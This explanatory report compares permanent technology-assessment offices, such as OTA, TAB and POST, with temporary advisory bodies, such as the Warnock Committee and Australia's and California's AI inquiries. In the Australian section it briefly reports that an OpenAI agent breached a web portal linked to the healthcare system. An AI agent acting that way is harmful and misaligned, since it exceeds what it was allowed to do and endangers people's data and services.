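# Standing expert bodies and one-off consultations as sources of advice on fast-moving technology

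## The two kinds of advisory body and how to compare them

Governments get expert advice on technology in two main ways. They keep permanent bodies, such as a technology assessment office attached to a parliament or a council of scientists that advises a president, and they convene temporary groups or call for evidence when a particular question comes up. Both are common. The United States had 916 federal advisory committees in 2006 (Groux, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018, *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees*), and the Dutch government lists around 250 independent committees alongside its permanent advisers (Government of the Netherlands, *Advisory system*).

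Parliaments feel the need for advice most, because a ministry has its own specialists and research budget, while a member of parliament voting on its plans usually has neither. Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, traces parliamentary advice on technology to this gap, which was one reason the US Congress founded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. In the early 1980s, French legislators concluded during debates on the nuclear, space and cable programmes that they could not evaluate the government's choices, and they set up their own office.

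Ministers employ experts but still seek outside advice, partly because many of their decisions are technical. Anne Glover, a former chief scientific adviser to the president of the European Commission, said this was especially true in the European Union (EU), where common standards make up most of policy (quoted in Allegra, 2026, *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions*). A government may also want backing for a position it already intends to take, or want to show voters that it followed a fair process, according to *The Once and Future Role of Policy Advice for Health Regulation* (2021), a chapter by someone who worked for a US bioethics commission. An advisory body can serve either purpose without changing anyone's mind.

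Some advisory bodies only inform. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology summarises research for members of parliament and leaves the policy to them. Technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects and of the policy options, usually goes further. The German parliament's technology assessment office, which Grunwald heads, lays out several courses of action and their consequences but does not pick one. Other bodies do recommend one. Groux and colleagues warn that advice without direction may be of little use to the decision-maker, while too much direction can look like experts taking over a decision that isn't theirs.

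Neither kind of body can compel anyone to follow its advice. A regulator can ban a product, while an adviser can only recommend a ban. The EU wrote this difference into law after the food scandals of the 1990s, especially "mad cow disease". As Allegra recounts, it gave the assessment of risks to a new European Food Safety Authority and left the decisions with the European Commission. In the US, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission served President Clinton between 1996 and 2001. Clinton accepted many of its recommendations on human cloning, but the White House rejected its recommendations on embryonic stem cells before the commission had formally submitted them.

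### From permanent to momentary

A standing body advises on a succession of questions and has no planned end. A one-off consultation is a temporary commission, expert group or call for evidence that ends once it has reported on its question. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses both. Its expert committee on essential medicines has worked since 1977. During the Zika outbreak of 2015 and 2016, the WHO convened a group to advise on ridding aircraft of disease-carrying insects, and the group ended when its advice came out.

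Both kinds of advisory body work under a mandate, the document that sets what a body may study, for whom and for how long. Reillon (2015) argues in *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the European Union* that each also needs a secretariat, the paid staff who support the appointed members and keep the records. The forms otherwise differ a good deal, and the table lists them from most to least permanent.

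| Form | Lifespan | Who sets the agenda | Who staffs it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary technology assessment office | No planned end | A parliamentary committee | Employed researchers, plus outside experts on contract | Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) |
| Standing commission | No planned end | Largely its own members | Academics chosen for their expertise | Scientific advisory boards of German ministries |
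| Treaty panel | No planned end | Member governments | Scientists whom governments put forward | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Science council | A few years, renewable | The head of government and the council's chairs | Unpaid members, with support from a ministry | US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) |
| Temporary commission | Until it reports | Whoever convenes it | Experts appointed for one question | WHO group on aircraft and insects |
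| Public call for evidence | Until the closing date | The ministry or committee that issues it | Officials, who sort what others send in | Open consultations of the European Commission |

"Treaty panel" is a loose name for a panel that many governments maintain together. The United Nations now has one for artificial intelligence (AI). The IPCC dates from 1988, and its member governments can change or delete parts of its report summaries. Parliamentary offices also vary. Their European network, EPTA, has 23 members, some outside Europe. Under EPTA's *Organisational rules*, an office can be a committee of politicians, a unit of the parliament's administration or an independent institute, but a full member must have its own budget and secretariat.

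At the other end of the table, a call for evidence has no members. Research centres, think tanks, campaign groups and individual experts submit whatever evidence they choose, and the officials who issued the call interpret it.

A government often uses several of these forms at once. In Germany, the ministries' boards choose many of their own topics. Ad hoc consultations play a growing role alongside them when decisions are urgent, according to SGI's *Recourse to Scientific Knowledge*, a review of how governments use expertise.

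Many real bodies fall between the two kinds. TAB began as a three-year pilot, and the Bundestag made it permanent in March 1993, according to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*. But parliament contracts out the running of the office and invites bids every five years, so the operator can be replaced even though the office is permanent. The same research institute in Karlsruhe has operated it since 1990. The present contract ends in August 2028 and pays for a team of ten researchers, on a total budget of about €2.6 million a year, according to KIT's *Technology Assessment* (2023), a press release from the institute's parent university.

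PCAST also falls between the two kinds, but for a different reason. American presidents have long kept such a council, but each version depends on an order that the next president can revoke. The current order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), sets a sunset date of January 2027, two years after the signing, when the council will end unless somebody renews it.

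The EU's Scientific Advice Mechanism, set up in 2015, deliberately combines the two kinds. Allegra describes a permanent secretariat of five to eight Commission officials working under up to seven chief advisers. The advisers serve terms of three to five years and spend 20 to 40 days a year on the job. For each topic, a consortium of European academies assembles a new working group, which reviews the evidence and then disbands. After the review, the advisers write a shorter opinion with recommendations.

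The bioethics commission is harder to classify. The 2021 chapter calls it ad hoc, and it did close after five years, but it took on a succession of questions, first cloning and then stem cells. In such cases it helps to ask which parts of a body last. If the secretariat and its files remain from one question to the next, the body has institutional memory (the records, contacts and experience it carries forward), even if every expert on the panel is new.

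### Four tests

Scholars of scientific advice commonly ask whether the advice is credible, relevant and legitimate. These questions are sensible but leave out time, which is the main difficulty with a technology that changes every few months. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, comes closer when it asks that advice in a crisis be "relevant, timely, trusted and actionable". This report compares the two kinds of body on timeliness, knowledge decay, trust and capture.

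Advice is timely if it arrives while the decision is still open. The evidence is mostly dates: when somebody decided to seek advice, when the body first met, when it reported and when the government acted. On 24 February 1997, Clinton gave his bioethics commission 90 days to report on cloning, and it took 103. That is fast, but the commission already existed, so the figure doesn't include start-up time, which is the time between the decision to seek advice and a new body's first working meeting. Start-up can take more than a year. President Trump signed the PCAST order in January 2025, and the first 13 outside members were named in March 2026 (Taylor 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*), when 14 of the council's 24 months had passed.

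Experts disagree about which kind is quicker in an emergency. Groux and colleagues cite the view that ad hoc committees suit "hot" issues and permanent ones suit long-term policy. Reillon reports the opposite advice, to write protocols beforehand and rely on existing bodies. The COVID-19 pandemic did not settle the question. Italy had to build advisory structures in a hurry, while Allegra mentions anecdotal evidence that existing structures elsewhere were a hindrance.

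Knowledge decay is the loss of accuracy or relevance of a report, or of its authors' expertise, as the technology changes. One could measure it by checking a report's main claims against later research. Few people do this, so the usual evidence is indirect, namely whether and how soon a body returns to its old reports. The French parliamentary office has updated earlier work on semiconductors, high-definition television and nuclear waste, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. An update is ambiguous evidence, since it means both that the first report had aged and that somebody was still there to notice. After a one-off consultation, there may be nobody left to notice that the report has aged. Piotrowski, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, describes ad hoc groups that disband on handing over their report and leave no one accountable for it.

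Some groups may trust an advisory body more than others do. According to the OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making*, the impact of advice depends partly on how its policy audience sees it and partly on how other interested parties do. Behaviour is better evidence of trust than statements of esteem. Relevant behaviour includes whether opposing parties cite the same report and whether a new majority keeps the body that the old one used. In June 2023 the responsible Bundestag committee voted unanimously to renew the contract for TAB, which is good evidence that the politicians who use it trust it. The vote is not evidence of public trust, and Grunwald concedes that few people outside parliament notice the office.

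Capture is the steady bending of advice towards the interests of those it concerns, by whatever route. Those with most to gain are often incumbents, the established companies or professions with a stake in how governments treat the technology. Membership lists are the easiest evidence to find. Of PCAST's first 13 outside members, 12 came from business and one was a university scientist. By comparison, Taylor counts eight university scientists among the 15 people who served in Trump's first term.

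A list like that establishes access, but not that the access changed the advice. To show that, one would need advice that repeatedly departs from the evidence in favour of somebody's interest, drafts that changed after a company objected, or a second body without such ties that answered the same question differently. Procedure also matters. Groux and colleagues point out that if a committee can only decide by consensus, an industry representative on it can veto whatever the industry dislikes.

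### Why the cases are hard to compare

Nearly all the evidence on these tests comes from case studies. Nobody has randomly assigned types of advisory body to governments, and governments choose between them for reasons that also affect the result. A minister facing a public outcry may appoint a temporary commission, while an uncontroversial, recurring question goes to a standing committee. If the commission's report then causes controversy and the committee's does not, the difference in questions may be the entire explanation.

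Pichler, König and colleagues (2026), in *Science, Policy, and Advice*, introduce a collection of studies of advisory systems and find no general evidence in it about which arrangement works best. Austrian science councils gained influence as they acquired their own legal status, staff and budget, but Spain's council lost influence as it became more independent. Pichler and colleagues argue that general evidence is lacking partly because "what would have happened otherwise" is hard to work out when advisers and officials shape a policy together.

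Survivorship bias makes this worse. Grunwald credits TAB's 35 years to features such as the rule that all parties must agree on its topics. He may well be right, but the bodies that last are the ones with staff to write their history, and a feature common among survivors proves little until someone checks whether the closed bodies had it too. The US office had a board split equally between Republicans and Democrats, but Congress still closed it in 1995. Grunwald also runs the office he is judging, and the 2021 chapter is likewise by someone who worked for the bioethics commission. Insiders know things that nobody else does, but they are rarely the first to call their own institution a failure.

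Some bodies' influence is also easier to measure than others'. When the Canadian government evaluated the Council of Canadian Academies in 2018, the evaluators had trouble measuring its effect because the council makes no recommendations that anyone could trace to a law. A body that only informs will therefore tend to seem less influential than one that makes recommendations, whatever its real effect.

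Comparisons that hold something fixed, such as one body before and after a reform or two bodies given the same question, deserve more weight. In one small example, the bioethics commission advised the same president on cloning and on stem cells. He accepted much of the cloning report, but his White House rejected the stem cell report. The form of the body was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

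## How a permanent office turns a question into a report

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published about 750 items between 1972 and 1995, including full assessments, background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, another of Congress's support agencies. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995) names Britain and Germany among the places that had copied or adapted OTA's methods. Houghton, a Republican congressman, led the effort to save OTA, so his praise needs some discounting.

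Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) were more critical. In 1992 the director asked five employees to examine how well the office analysed policy. They read 18 full reports, interviewed people in Congress who used OTA's work, and reported the results in *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). Managers had chosen the reports as examples of good analysis, so figures based on them may overstate how good the office's analysis was.

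### One assessment, step by step

An assessment usually began with conversations between OTA and a committee's staff, followed by a formal letter. Under the 1972 act, only a committee chair, OTA's board or its director could start one. A chair could also ask on behalf of the senior member of the minority party, and in practice the two usually asked together. Limiting who could make requests kept 535 members of Congress from overwhelming a small office, but it also meant that most of them never dealt with OTA directly, which hurt the office in 1995.

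According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*, OTA's staff then checked whether they had the people for the job, whether OTA could answer the question well, and whether both parties were interested. Congress's support agencies also circulated a list of their current research every two weeks to avoid duplicating work. If the request passed, the director took a proposal to the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, so neither party could approve a study alone.

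OTA kept poor records of how long these early steps took. The 1993 reviewers tried to measure the time from board approval to publication but found the data unreliable, partly because some projects had started late.

OTA then put together a team, which averaged four people including the project director. From the 1985 budget onwards Congress capped the office at 143 employees, so OTA hired many of its researchers for one assessment at a time and bought other expertise from contractors. It brought contractors in while the team was still defining the question. This lowered the risk of spending a year on the wrong question, but OTA often had to revise the contracts because the scope changed. In 1979 the chairman of a Senate subcommittee raised allegations that many contracts had run over budget or over time, and OTA said the main reason was changes in scope.

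Each major study had an advisory panel of technical experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA wanted a wide range of views and did not try to get the panel to agree. OTA alone was responsible for the conclusions, so no panel member could veto a finding. Fred Wood, who worked at OTA, recalled that consultation could be slow and still leave some groups dissatisfied.

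The research was often simpler than the process around it. About half of the 18 teams held workshops, and about a fifth used quantitative analysis. To develop options for Congress, teams relied mostly on brainstorming or on the "project director sitting and thinking". About eight of the 18 reports had little or no analysis of what the options would cost or achieve. This was a serious weakness, because almost all the congressional staff the reviewers consulted agreed that OTA should analyse any options it presented.

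OTA staff and outside experts then reviewed the draft several times before it went to the director and finally to the board, which had to authorise publication. The outside experts could catch errors, and the board's review gave both parties a chance to object before the press saw the report. But the review was slow. Several participants at a 2018 Georgetown University workshop blamed the breadth of the studies and the rigour of peer review for reports taking 18 months or more.

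Finally, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) sent the report to the committee that had asked for it, sent a summary to every member of Congress, and released the report to the public. Publication made it hard for a committee to suppress an answer it disliked. The office's flow chart in *The OTA Legacy* shows the work continuing after publication with hearings, staff briefings and contact with the executive branch.

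This process normally took 18 months to two years, according to *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary 1995, *New York Times*). The 18 reports in the internal review took 26 months on average, and the slowest took more than three years. They averaged 254 pages, but most of the congressional staff the reviewers interviewed had time to read only the summary. A Congress lasts two years, so a committee could easily have a new chair, or a new majority, by the time its report arrived.

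### Biometrics at the border: one report and its dates

OTA's records make it hard to follow an OTA study from request to decision. The dates are clearer for an experiment that Congress ordered at its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office), six years after closing OTA.

In 2001 congressional negotiators set aside up to $500,000 for GAO to try out one technology assessment and report by 15 June 2002, but they didn't name a topic. Three senators asked for a study of border control technologies, and six House members wrote in support of the pilot. After talks with congressional staff, GAO settled on biometrics, the identification of people by fingerprints, faces and other bodily features. It used its normal audit procedures and took advice from 35 outside experts at two meetings it convened through the National Academies, private bodies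 of scientists that advise the US government. GAO published the report in November 2002, five months late.

By then Congress had passed the Enhanced Border Security and Visa Entry Reform Act, which became law in May 2002 and required visas to carry biometric identifiers by October 2004. Even a report delivered on time would have come too late for that vote, although it could still have helped the officials who had to carry out the law.

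The pilot was also meant to help Congress decide whether GAO should do this sort of work regularly. A 2004 bill to set up a permanent capability did not pass, and Congress first provided dedicated money, $2.5 million, in the budget for 2008. The report, which came too late for one decision, was therefore about five years early for this one. Some of what people call slowness in an advisory office is a mismatch between its own schedule and the timing of the decisions it informs, which it does not control.

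### Was OTA too slow?

Both supporters and opponents of OTA complained that its reports came too late. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, said the reports came out after Congress had written the laws they could have influenced. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, admitted to Leary that this sometimes happened, but said that when asked, OTA's researchers issued shorter interim reports or testified at hearings before a study was finished.

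At its busiest, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) testified more than once a week on average, according to Houghton, and one study of climate change helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. But one team in the 1993 review had spent as much time analysing bills as writing its full report, and the reviewers thought that interim products inevitably delayed the final one. Several congressional staff still told the reviewers that they were frustrated by the lack of something smaller and faster. The staff rarely mentioned OTA's briefings, though the reviewers hadn't asked about them.

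OTA's defenders also pointed out that a late report could be useful to a later Congress. The reviewers found several cases in which a report contributed to laws passed up to five years later. OTA reissued its 1975 report on oil tanker safety in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Walker replied in 2001 that late reports might have intellectual value but didn't help Congress do its job. He meant that Congress was paying for advice on its own votes. His argument seems right for fast-moving bills but weaker for subjects like nuclear waste, which come back every few years.

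The best evidence that OTA could have worked faster is that it finished some reports quickly. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took about six months, and *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* took 15 months with only one person working on it. Congressional staff and OTA's own people thought both reports were good. Each report's project director had already run several assessments and knew something about the field.

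That kind of experience is supposed to be the main advantage of a permanent office. OTA had it, but mostly in particular employees. The reviewers found that its programmes rarely shared methods, and many first-time study directors felt adrift and wanted a mentor. An office can last 20 years without much institutional memory if each new team has to work out the job for itself.

Working faster would also have had a drawback. One outside expert urged OTA's leaders to resist short-term requests, arguing that OTA was the one place in the federal government that could think about longer-term issues. On balance, the criticism that OTA was slow holds up for its full reports but is less convincing for its work as a whole.

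### Did it duplicate other people's work?

Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, conceded in 1995 that OTA had done a good job. But he argued that the Congressional Research Service and GAO already had scientific staff and could do the same work, as could the National Academies or private contractors. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the Congressional Research Service was busy with requests from individual members.

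OTA's closure was a rough test of whether others were already doing its work, and it suggested they were not. GAO's head, Charles Bowsher, said his agency "obviously" lacked the expertise for most of OTA's high-technology reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP*. GAO had just shrunk from at least 5,300 staff to 3,500. A director at the Congressional Research Service also said her agency couldn't duplicate OTA. Congress turned to the National Academies more often for a while, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. GAO published its first technology assessment seven years after OTA closed.

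Agency heads have an incentive to say that they can't take on extra work without extra money, so the seven-year gap is stronger evidence than their word. It suggests that nobody else was producing the same studies, at least not in a form that Congress used. It doesn't show that Congress needed the studies, and Packard could fairly have replied that Congress managed without them.

The National Academies also advise Congress differently, usually by bringing experts together to agree on what it should do. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that many members of Congress don't want to be told what to do and would rather have a trustworthy account of the pros and cons of each option.

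### Was it biased?

The worst dispute was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. By 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was attacking an OTA study of the plan. Heritage charged that at least one division of OTA had put the political goal of discrediting the initiative ahead of balanced analysis, and that the study had disclosed highly sensitive information. Experts from the initiative's office and from Los Alamos, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the study's technical accuracy.

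OTA's director at the time, John Gibbons, picked three analysts to review the study. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it. Heritage answered that all three had been unsympathetic to missile defence. The critics included people who worked on the programme, and Gibbons had chosen the defenders, so neither group could convince anyone who didn't already agree with it. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, was still calling OTA's missile defence work "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a former Democratic congressman, said in 2016 that OTA had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

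In the same paper, Heritage also praised OTA's independence and thought its quality control was about as careful as that of its sister agencies. It worried most about products that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. That concern is an argument for the slow procedure, because a study that both parties have approved in advance is harder for either to disown.

In the internal review, the five reviewers found lapses of objectivity, mostly minor, in about a third of the 18 reports, and thought that one report could be accused of outright advocacy. They didn't find that OTA favoured either party. But only a few of the reports included any option for less federal intervention, and the reviewers warned that this could look like ideological bias. A Republican who believed in smaller government could have read many OTA reports that were each factually fair and still felt that they all leaned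 one way.

The reviewers also found that bias is hard to measure. Four former congressional staffers, from both parties, had independently read ten of the same reports. The reviewers and the staffers each found lapses in five of the ten, but they agreed about only four reports, two with lapses and two without. If each group had picked five reports at random, they would have agreed about five on average.

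Many people, including Leary, believed OTA wasn't allowed to recommend a policy. The reviewers found no such rule in the 1972 act or in any board policy that they could locate. Seven of the 18 reports contained open or disguised recommendations, and the reviewers thought the evidence justified them in three of those reports.

How OTA received its questions may have mattered more than any of this. Only committee chairs could make requests on behalf of their committees, and Democrats chaired every House committee from OTA's founding until 1995. As a result, the House tended to ask questions that interested Democrats, however balanced OTA's answers were.

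### The closure, and a law that is still on the books

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government. According to Coates in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, they said they wanted to start with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year and employed around 200 people, including temporary staff, so closing it was a small saving but an easy one to point to.

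OTA's neutrality left it with few defenders. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told Leary. New members and new committee chairs knew little about the office, which most of them had never been able to use. It also lacked a full board, because the House never formally appointed its board members in the new Congress, leaving only the senators to run the office.

Houghton proposed a compromise that would have cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs, reduced the budget to $15 million and moved what remained into the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that a merger would substantially harm the research service, and the plan failed. OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Its staff worked to the end and were due to publish 60 to 65 reports that year, compared with about 50 in a usual year. But they had to abandon several large studies, including one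 on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA could legally reopen if Congress funded it and appointed a new board and advisory council. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget included nothing. That same year, the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit, published a review commissioned by Congress that didn't evaluate reopening OTA. One member of the review's panel explained that Congress had for 25 years chosen not to revive OTA, so he doubted there was enough support to sustain it.

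### What GAO took over

GAO's unit grew slowly at first, producing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, about one a year. In 2019, encouraged by Congress, GAO set up a separate science and technology team. The team had 49 staff that year and a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025).

GAO's team published 32 full assessments between 2019 and February 2025, or about five a year. Six came out in 2024, including two on generative AI. OTA released about 24 full reports in a typical year, judging by its internal review, so GAO has replaced perhaps a quarter of the long studies by number.

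GAO has put much of its effort into faster products. It has issued 53 two-page briefings on topics such as deepfakes and drone swarms, each typically taking three months. In 2024 it also gave more than 90 technical consultations to committees and members, some within 24 hours. It advised one committee continuously for six months on several AI bills before the committee voted on changes to them. OTA's users were asking for this kind of help in 1993, and GAO seems clearly better at providing it than OTA was with its long reports.

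Unlike OTA, GAO often begins an assessment on its own initiative, so that it can serve several committees at once. Its 2023 report on fusion energy was for four committees and eight individual members. This avoids the wait for a chair's letter and a board's approval that OTA faced, and it reaches members whom OTA's rules excluded. The drawback is that no evenly split board has agreed to the question beforehand. GAO reports that it has "substantially closed" the gaps in scientific support that the 2019 review identified, but it was writing for the committees that set its budget. Its figures are mostly counts of products and don't show whether the advice changed any votes.

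### Long studies in Germany, short briefings in Britain

The German parliament's office, TAB, stayed closer to OTA's model, although its ten researchers can't cover anything like the range that OTA did. All parties must agree on TAB's topics, whereas one or two board members from the other party could be enough to get an OTA study approved. The German rule makes it harder for anyone to dismiss a study later as the other side's project, but it probably keeps some of the most divisive questions off the list. Long studies on agreed topics suit problems that will still be there in a few years, but they are a poor fit for a bill due for a vote next month.

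Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has 13 permanent staff and can produce roughly 30 major briefings a year, each taking three to six months, according to Bennett's *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026). Bennett runs the office, so he is a good source on its procedures but less independent in judging its value.

POST collects suggestions from members of parliament, its own staff and its board, which includes members of both houses and outside researchers. It asks parliament's other research teams whether they are already working on the same subjects. Then it ranks the proposals by how much they would help members, how timely they are, how much POST's approach would add, and whether the parliamentary libraries have already covered them. The shortlist goes to the board, which meets about four times a year.

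After that POST announces the project and invites researchers to send in evidence, usually for six to eight weeks. The writing follows a 13-week schedule:

- In weeks one to three, the author settles the scope and reads enough to find the main themes and the people worth talking to.
- In weeks two to five, the author interviews up to 15 people from universities, companies, public interest groups and government.
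- By week eight, the author and a supervisor have a complete first draft.

The briefing can't be longer than 3,600 words, not counting the summary, which has to make sense on its own because many members will read nothing else. If the call for evidence and the writing run one after the other, they take about five months, and a suggestion that just misses a board meeting may wait another three. POST is much faster than OTA was, but not fast enough for a sudden crisis. It covers more urgent topics in a shorter format called the rapid response. In May 2026 POST published rapid responses on military targeting networks and on climate tipping points within two days of each other.

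To work this quickly, POST doesn't try to review all the evidence, and it usually offers a short section on points to consider where OTA compared policy options. Most of its authors are doctoral students on 13-week fellowships paid for by outside research funders. OTA's quick reports depended on veterans who already knew their subjects, whereas POST gives a newcomer a fixed timetable, a template and an experienced supervisor. Much of the institutional memory is therefore in the procedure and remains when an author leaves, but the procedure can't supply the technical judgement of somebody who has followed a field for ten years.

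## How a one-off consultation works and what remains when it ends

Unlike an established office, a temporary body begins with no staff, files or usual way of working, and it has to find or borrow these before anyone can start on the question. The people who convene it also take the risk that one report won't be enough, because the body won't exist afterwards to write another.

### From trigger to dissolution

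A one-off consultation begins when something makes a government or parliament want advice, such as a scandal, a scientific breakthrough or a bill that politicians can't agree on. In Australia in 2026, the trigger was an opposition proposal for a parliamentary inquiry into AI. The government agreed, and on 20 August both houses voted to create a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

Whoever convenes the body then writes its mandate, usually called the "terms of reference". *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing, counts 13 areas in this committee's terms, including copyright and national security. The committee had to report by 30 November, which gave it 102 days, or about eight days per area. Written submissions closed after less than four weeks. A committee with such a broad mandate and short deadline has no time to commission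 research, so it tends to summarise what witnesses tell it.

The next step is to appoint the members. A select committee is made up of politicians, but a minister usually picks the members of an expert group. In early 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, chose 12 people to advise on rules for high-risk uses of AI. According to FST Media, a trade news site, they included AI researchers, lawyers and the chief scientist of CSIRO, the national research agency. They first met on 2 February, less than five weeks after Husic announced the policy they were to work on, and were due to finish on 30 June. A minister can move this fast partly because a five-month appointment is a small commitment.

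The body then gathers evidence from written submissions, hearings and private meetings. New events can still change its work. In September 2026 Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had in June breached a web portal linked to the healthcare system. The joint committee was already sitting, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to it in October. On 12 October the committee sent the prime minister a letter of early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the letter cited the breach and proposed placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies. The committee's mandate was broad enough to cover the breach without being rewritten.

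The early letter also caused a dispute. David Pocock, an independent senator, complained that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up a copy before the committee sent it. A reporter saw the notes, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The adviser had made some suggestions and written "fine" beside other passages. The committee's two chairs, one from each main party, insisted they were working independently. The notes show that the government saw the advice early and commented on it, but not that the committee changed anything as a result.

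The final report was out by 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations, including one for an AI safety regulator. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the prime minister had already raised that idea on 10 November, as the committee noted. The inquiry took only three months, but it was still two weeks behind the government on one of its main points.

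A select committee ends when it reports, so it cannot press the government to respond. The Australian Senate set up a temporary committee on 26 March 2024 to study the adoption of AI, and the committee delivered its final report that November. The Australian Government (2026) responded on 1 April 2026, about 16 months later, which was twice as long as the inquiry had taken. Much of the response describes a national AI plan that ministers had published in the meantime.

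Governments can also respond to a review on the day it is published. On 10 November 2026 the Australian prime minister's department published a review of AI-related cyber risks, prompted by the OpenAI breach, and the prime minister accepted all 18 recommendations that day. But advice is easy to accept quickly when it commits a government to very little, and several of these recommendations are only requests for officials to consider something. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation on compulsory incident reports, for example, has no start date and creates no duty.

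### The Warnock Committee

Britain's Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology is the most commonly cited example of a temporary body that worked. The trigger was the birth in July 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The government responded four years later, in July 1982, by appointing 16 people under Mary Warnock, a philosopher, to consider what rules the new techniques needed. The members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and Anne McLaren, a leading biologist of early development.

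The committee reported two years later, in July 1984. It proposed a licensing authority for fertility clinics and embryo research, and a ban on agencies that arrange surrogacy. Its best-known proposal was to let scientists study a human embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation, with criminal penalties for going further. Around then the primitive streak appears, the first visible trace of the future body. After that the embryo can no longer normally split into twins, so some members saw the streak's appearance as the beginning of an individual.

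Not all members accepted the compromise. Three opposed any research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specially for research. The committee printed their dissents with the report. It couldn't claim to speak for everybody, but it had shown politicians where its members disagreed and offered a line that most members could defend.

Parliament acted on the proposals at very different speeds. It banned commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985, within months of a press uproar over a British woman who had carried a baby for money. That same year, it came close to rejecting the proposals on embryo research. The member of parliament Enoch Powell introduced a bill to prohibit such research, and the House of Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66 at its first major vote. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available. The government consulted the public again in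 1986 and set out its plans in 1987. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, with the 14-day limit and the licensing authority that became Britain's fertility regulator.

The committee no longer existed when this happened, so its proposals depended on people and organisations that had no duty to promote them. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which applied much of the Warnock scheme without any legal power. McLaren served on it. Warnock entered the House of Lords the same year and argued for her committee's conclusions there.

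The Warnock case is good evidence that a temporary body's advice can last. The core of its 1984 report became law six years later, and the 14-day limit still stood decades after that. The case is weaker evidence that temporary bodies work in general, because survivorship bias affects reports as well as offices, and people remember this report because it became law. The six-year wait did less damage than it might have because the scientists were mostly willing to follow a voluntary rule.

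### California's working group

California went from question to law much faster. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for something risky. The same day, he announced that he would seek advice from outside experts. Three people led the resulting group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

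The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and took public comments for three weeks. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on 17 June. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. The experts didn't endorse any bill. In July Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, amended a narrower one, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations more closely. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

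| What the working group proposed | What the 2025 law contains |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose how they handle safety | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks |
| A system for reporting harmful incidents | Reports to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
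| Testing by independent outsiders, with legal protection for good-faith researchers | Developers must describe their use of outside evaluators, but need not use any, and researchers get no new protection |
| Thresholds that don't rest on computing power alone and that officials can update | Thresholds based on computing power and, for the strictest duties, annual revenue above $500 million, with a state department recommending updates each year |

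Most of the group's main proposals reached the law in some form, though the one on outside testing was weakened the most. This doesn't prove that the report influenced the law, because the vetoed bill already had whistleblower protection, incident reports and published safety plans, so Wiener hardly needed the group to suggest them. The July amendments are better evidence of influence. Before then, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and Wiener credited the group when he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

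The group probably mattered most because it helped end a standoff. Newsom had rejected one bill and needed grounds for signing another, and he could hardly dismiss experts he had picked himself. The process was also fast, because the leaders could start quickly with researchers from their own institutions and a suitable bill was already before the legislature when they finished. Warnock's committee had also borrowed staff, from the civil service, but no minister was waiting to sign a bill.

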